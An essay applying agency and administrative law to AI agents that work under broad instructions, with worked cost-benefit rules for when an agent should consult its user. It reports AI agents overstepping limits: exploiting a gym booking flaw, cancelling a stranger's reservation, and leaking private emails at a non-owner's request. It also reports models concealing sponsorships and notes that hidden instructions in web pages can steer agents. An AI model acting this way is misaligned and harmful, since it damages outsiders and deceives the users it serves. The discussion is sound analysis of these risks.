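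The legal scholar Evan Criddle applies fiduciary ideas more widely, arguing in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006) and later work that agencies hold power for the public's benefit and owe the public care, loyalty and fair treatment. On his account, an official does not meet these duties just by obeying the President or guessing what Congress would like. But "the public" includes both the owner of a coal plant and the people who breathe its smoke. An official acting as trustee for both needs a standard for choosing between them, and the statute may be the only one she has.

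The trustee picture fits the Federal Reserve best. Congress protected its governors from removal at will, and witnesses at a 1935 hearing warned against letting it become "a political instrumentality of the party in power". The picture also fits bodies that only decide individual claims, because claimants want a fair decision rather than one that matches the President's programme or the latest views of Congress. One such body was the commission that compensated prisoners of the Second World War, whose members the Supreme Court protected from removal at will in 1958.

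The comparison to a trustee only partly fitted the FTC. Some early supporters of commissions hoped that neutral experts would run them, but Gorsuch points out that Humphrey seems to have owed his seat to party loyalty, and perhaps to his connections with the timber industry. The FTC also prosecutes companies, which trustees do not do. The comparison never fitted the EPA, because the President has always been able to remove its Administrator at will.

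Congress might still try to give commissions some independence in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a large majority, before a commission can act, so that the President's party would need a vote from the other side. This would slow a commission down, and the President could still dismiss the members whose votes it needed. On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

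## AI agents given open mandates

AI agents, which have gone on sale since Barrett wrote about the orchard in 2023, resemble the grocer's clerk more closely than a trustee or a President does. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how Operator orders groceries, reserves restaurant tables and books flights through a web browser. People instruct such systems in everyday language and leave out most of the details.

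*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. Instead of shopping locally, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a 2024 talk about the paper, Shavit changed the order to a California roll from a nearby restaurant and priced the ticket at $2,000.

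In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite the cheesecake example and add one of their own. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands an assistant a document and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, because the employer set no limit, the job was urgent and people commonly use FedEx.

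The plane ticket fails the same test. "Japanese" describes the cake, and ingredients such as cream cheese and eggs can be bought without flying anywhere. A court could reach this result without the major questions doctrine because the agent misread its instruction, whereas the babysitter's trip fit the literal words of hers.

The babysitter may also have enjoyed the rollercoasters, but the AI agent won't go on the trip to Japan, so Gorsuch's worry that agents will exploit loose language for their own benefit has less force here. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The companies that build them do have interests, and those may matter more.

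### The cheesecake and the five questions

On most of the five questions, the cheesecake errand resembles the grocer's more closely than any statute does. One user wrote the instruction and left it broad out of haste, because people don't want to "tell their life story", as Shavit and colleagues put it, to get help with a cake. The agent was working for that user and had no conflicting orders from anyone else. It could have messaged the user's phone and had an answer within seconds.

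The user can also end the agent's authority immediately, and the agent cannot veto the decision. The user can disconnect the agent from the credit card, which removes its ability to spend as well as its permission.

But a right to revoke helps only before the agent acts. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete. A grocer has some time to call back a clerk who has set off for the orchard. An AI agent may buy the ticket moments after it receives the request, and the user then loses $2,000 despite having complete control over the agent.

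Shavit and colleagues point out that several parties could have prevented the purchase. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The business that deployed the agent could have required the user's approval before any payment, and the user could have kept the card details private. Even the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking. These parties are easy to overlook in a simple errand, but they become important when their instructions differ.

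### A service to keep running over the weekend

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets online tells an AI agent to "keep the service running this weekend". The agent can restart servers, rent more on the company's account, change settings and delete files.

This instruction is deliberately broad. The operations manager who typed it does not know what will break, and would not need the agent if she did. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who drafted the third Restatement, to show that principals sometimes leave instructions open on purpose. They may trust the agent's training or be unable to list every contingency in advance. Kagan gave much the same reasons for broad statutes.

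Other departments have written instructions too. The finance department has limited what anyone may spend without approval. The security team has forbidden staff to switch off the check that catches stolen credit cards. The legal department wants customer records kept for a year. Each rule made sense to the people who wrote it, but nobody has compared these rules with the manager's instruction.

Firms outside the ticket company also shape what its agent does. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer that trains a model, the deployer that builds a product on it, and the user who sets the task. The ticket company might have bought its agent from a software firm that built it on an OpenAI model. In that case, OpenAI shapes the model's general behaviour, the software firm adds standing instructions that the ticket company may never see, and the ticket company types the request. In *AI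 Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues add the businesses that host the model and supply its tools. They conclude that nobody can say for certain who the principal is.

Like delegation by Congress, the weekend case involves a deliberately broad instruction, several authors, and an agent that answers to more than one of them. If OpenAI updates the model on Saturday, the agent may also read the manager's sentence differently on Sunday, much as the EPA read section 111 differently after an election brought in a new President.

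The manager does not face the obstacles that Congress faces in correcting an agency. She can change her instruction by typing another sentence, while Congress would have to pass another Act. The departments work for one company, so they can quickly settle a disagreement by asking the chief executive. The agent did not bargain over its instructions or acquire a right to block new ones.

Under the old law, a ship's master who could not reach the owners could borrow money in an emergency, but the mine manager in *Hawtayne v. Bourne* could not. An AI agent whose company keeps an engineer on call is in the mine manager's position, since it can ask for instructions. If nobody answers, the agent has a better claim to the master's powers, but only for temporary measures until someone can be reached.

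### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow. The edition of October 27, 2025 consists mostly of instructions addressed to the model. One part, the "chain of command", covers how the model should "prioritize and reconcile multiple instructions". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In the weekend case, OpenAI's instructions would override the software firm's, and the software firm's would override the ticket company's.

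The chain of command gives the lowest rank to the person who wants the task done. Under agency law, co-principals rank equally, and a subagent must put the original principal's wishes ahead of those of the agent who hired him.

There are good reasons for this order. A firm that sells a ticketing agent needs its safety limits to hold when a customer asks the agent to ignore them, and OpenAI wants to prevent its models from seriously harming anyone. But the user may not know what the higher-ranking instructions are. A traveller who asks such an agent for the best flight could be in the position of a parent whose babysitter takes orders from the owner of the amusement park. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models, the kind of AI system that most such agents run on. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed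 the sponsorship.

The ranking also does not resolve conflicts between instructions of equal rank. The manager's order and the finance department's spending limit both come from the ticket company, so if they conflict, the agent has the same problem the EPA had with the two versions of section 111(d). Unlike the EPA, the agent can ask somebody which one to follow.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a limit on reasoning from purposes. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to "pursue autonomously" that goal. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case. This precaution is sensible because almost any action could benefit humanity on some theory, so a model that treated the phrase as a grant of authority could claim nearly unlimited power. Judges who favour narrow readings have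 the same fear about statutes that tell an agency to protect the public. The precaution is easier to justify for software, because OpenAI can give a model more specific instructions whenever it likes.

### Agency law without a legal agent

Kolt applies both economists' principal-agent theory and the law of agency to AI agents. He thinks the theory is better for identifying problems and the law is better for supplying principles to deal with them. In his main example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The user does not specify the platform, the goods, the customers or how the agent may advertise.

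Kolt follows the Restatement in arguing that the agent should reasonably infer what the user wants, and should sometimes go back and ask. A ban on illegal conduct would help but would leave many doubtful cases, so he proposes a general duty of loyalty to the user as a guide to interpretation. He also favours training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, because an uncertain agent is more likely to ask. He is less hopeful about the usual ways of controlling human agents, because pay, supervision and lawsuits may not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

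Desai and Riedl go further and argue that software is not an agent in law, because an agency relationship requires consent, which software cannot give. The law also disciplines agents by making them pay for their breaches, and that threat has no effect on a program. They worry that calling software an agent will help companies avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in a similar way after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

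Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for the methods. Much of their confidence rests on APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another. An AI agent can buy blueberries from a shop only if the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can set limits that the agent cannot override. They would still borrow directly from the law in one respect, by having developers train AI agents to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from computer scientists' usual account of agents.

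The comparison is still useful despite their caution, because an instruction can have a best reading even if no one involved is a legal agent. Section 2.02's standard of what a reasonable agent would understand works well enough for software. The other half of the test for actual authority is harder to apply, because it requires the agent actually to believe that the principal wants the act, and Kolt notes that researchers are still trying to find out what an AI system "knows". Courts that apply the test to AI agents would probably have to rely only on what a reasonable reader would understand, as Barrett does with statutes.

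A company can also restrict an AI agent by technical means, such as withholding a password, so it relies less on the wording of its instructions. Congress can forbid the EPA to issue a rule, but a statute cannot physically stop an official from signing it. Shavit and colleagues warn that technical barriers may become less effective as AI agents improve. For example, an agent that cannot make a purchase itself might email a person and persuade them to make it.

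### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An incident in Australia exposes a weakness in the argument from APIs. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant exploited a flaw in the booking system to reserve places for him months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he then wanted to move up a waitlist, the assistant discovered that any user could cancel another user's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

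A business's interface blocks only the requests its designers thought to refuse. The gym's system accepted the cancellation, so in Desai and Riedl's terms the gym had cooperated, though it never intended to allow cancellations like this one.

A reasonable person asked to move the man up the list would assume that he meant within the rules of the queue. Judged only by his goal, the assistant's conduct would seem mostly acceptable, because he did move up. But even his express permission would not have entitled the assistant to take somebody else's place. The stranger who lost that place resembles a company that resists a regulation, because he never chose to deal with the agent and was harmed by its broad reading of its instructions. In cases like this, reading instructions strictly mainly protects outsiders.

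Axios placed the episode among "far more ominous" disclosures about AI agents. Cheong and colleagues describe several failures from a 2026 study by Shapira and others. In one, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private information after someone other than their owner called the request urgent. In another, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger's request about its files, but obeyed anyway. Narrower wording from the owner would not have prevented that, since the agent had already recognized what it should do.

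Other failures have nothing to do with authority. In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small office shop. Desai and Riedl report that Claude turned down good offers, fell for customers' tricks about stocking tungsten cubes, and sold goods at a loss. Claude's job was to run the shop, so it had the authority to set prices. The grocer would complain of such a clerk's carelessness, which agency law treats under a separate duty of care.

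### When an agent should ask

Under a simple rule, an agent should consult its principal when the chance of misreading its instructions (p), multiplied by the loss the misreading would cause (L), exceeds the loss from the delay in asking (c), or pL > c.

Suppose the agent sees a 2% chance that the user does not want the $2,000 ticket. The expected loss from buying it without asking is 0.02 × $2,000 = $40. If answering a question would take $5 worth of the user's time, the agent should ask. It should buy without asking only if the chance of a misreading is below $5/$2,000, or 0.25%.

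Under the rule, the agent should also leave the user alone when the expected loss is small. If the shop has run out of one brand of cream cheese, the agent might estimate a 30% chance that the user would dislike a substitute. That mistake would cost perhaps $3, so the expected loss is 90 cents and the agent should choose for itself. A ticket that the user could cancel for $50 would also fall below the threshold, since a 2% chance of losing $50 is an expected loss of $1. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggest that users can review an action afterwards if it is easy to reverse.

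All this assumes that asking corrects the mistake. Shavit warned in his talk that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. If r is the chance that the user notices the problem, the agent should ask only when rpL > c. Needless questions lower r, which makes the necessary ones less useful. If a tired user catches one misreading in ten, asking about the ticket saves $4 on average, which is less than the $5 the question costs.

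For the ticket company's agent, the cost of asking depends on the time of day. Suppose the site goes down on Saturday night, each minute offline costs $50 in sales, and the engineer on call takes 20 minutes to wake up and answer. Asking her then costs the company $1,100, which is $1,000 in lost sales plus the $100 it pays her for a night call.

| Step the agent is considering | Chance the company would object | Loss if it does | Expected loss | What the agent should do |
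|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 1% | $500 | $5 | Go ahead |
| Rent extra servers | 10% | $3,000 | $300 | Go ahead and report it |
| Delete old customer records to free space | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | Ask |

The table omits switching off the fraud check because the security team has forbidden it. An agent does not need to estimate what the company wants when the company has already told it. The agent can ask for an exception, but a general order to keep the service running does not grant one. The same applies to renting servers if that would break the finance department's limit.

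If the engineer does not pick up for eight hours, the cost of asking rises to about $24,000, and the agent should delete the records according to the rule, which is probably wrong. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt should choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and here it could move the records to rented storage. The rule compares asking with only one other step, so an agent has to look for milder steps before using it.

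A harder problem is that the agent must estimate p, the chance of a misreading, itself. An agent that thinks "Japanese cheesecake" means a trip to Japan is unlikely to put that chance at 2%, and if it puts it at zero, it will never ask. Desai and Riedl quote Anthropic's report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. Some of the remaining failures surely came from a lack of skill rather than a misunderstanding, but an agent with a vague mandate has little reason to be 99.75% sure that it has read the mandate correctly.

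An agency that must ask Congress may wait years for an answer, so the same caution costs far more. Suppose a rule would bring $1 billion in benefits a year and Congress would take three years to answer, so that asking costs $3 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the agency has misread the statute, and a misreading would do $2 billion of damage a year for five years, the expected loss from going ahead is $2 billion, and the agency should act. But if a President's veto would keep the mistaken rule in force for 20 years, the expected loss is $8 billion and the agency should wait. The agency therefore has more reason to act without asking when Congress is slow to answer, and less when Congress would struggle to take power back. An AI agent's user can usually answer quickly and take power back easily.

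### Express permission for large steps

By analogy with the major questions doctrine, one could argue that AI agents should take no extraordinary step without clear permission. Shavit and colleagues propose defaults close to this. They say an agent should assume that users would rather it did not spend their money, unless they specifically ask it to. They also suggest requiring approval for actions such as large, irreversible payments.

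Such a rule is easier to defend for software than for statutes. The size of a payment is easy to check, whereas the agent's confidence in its own reading of its instructions may be worthless. A clear statement also takes very little effort from a user, who can tap "yes". Barrett worried about a "clarity tax" on Congress, which has to pass a bill to make such a statement.

Gorsuch's strict version of the rule also has an advantage here over Barrett's. Barrett's approach lets an agent rely on context, such as the tickets on the counter or the user's week of searching for flights to Tokyo. A babysitter can usually tell whether the parent left the tickets there. AI agents are worse at judging where context came from because, as Cheong and colleagues explain, outsiders can hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. An outsider could use a web page to make it look as if the user would welcome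 a plane ticket, but faking the user's approval would be much harder if the software collects it through a separate channel.

But users often grant open mandates to avoid being asked questions. The operations manager put the agent in charge for the weekend so that her staff could sleep. If it needs express permission for every large step, it will wake them whenever something serious happens, and she will have handed over only work that was hardly worth delegating. Kolt acknowledges that requests for clarification can undermine the value of having an agent.

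In his example, a user who wants $1 million from a $100,000 investment has asked for large steps, because the agent cannot reach that goal without buying a lot of stock. If every purchase above $1,000 needed approval, the user would be running the business. Spending $40,000 on stock is ordinary under that mandate because the user provided the money for it, but borrowing another $40,000 in the user's name would be extraordinary. A sensible rule therefore has to compare each step with the instruction, as courts did when they asked whether a power was incidental to an express one.

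The ticket company could avoid some of the trouble by giving clearer permission on Friday. It cannot list every repair the agent might need, for the same reason that Congress could not list every future method of cutting emissions, but it can list the results it wants to prevent. The manager might let the agent spend up to $5,000, forbid it to destroy anything that the company cannot restore, and tell it to wake the engineer before any step that would make customers lose their tickets. Within those limits, the agent could choose repairs that nobody had thought of.

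She would also need to say what the agent should do if it is unsure and nobody answers. An agent that has learned only to avoid unauthorized steps may do nothing, leaving the site down until Monday.
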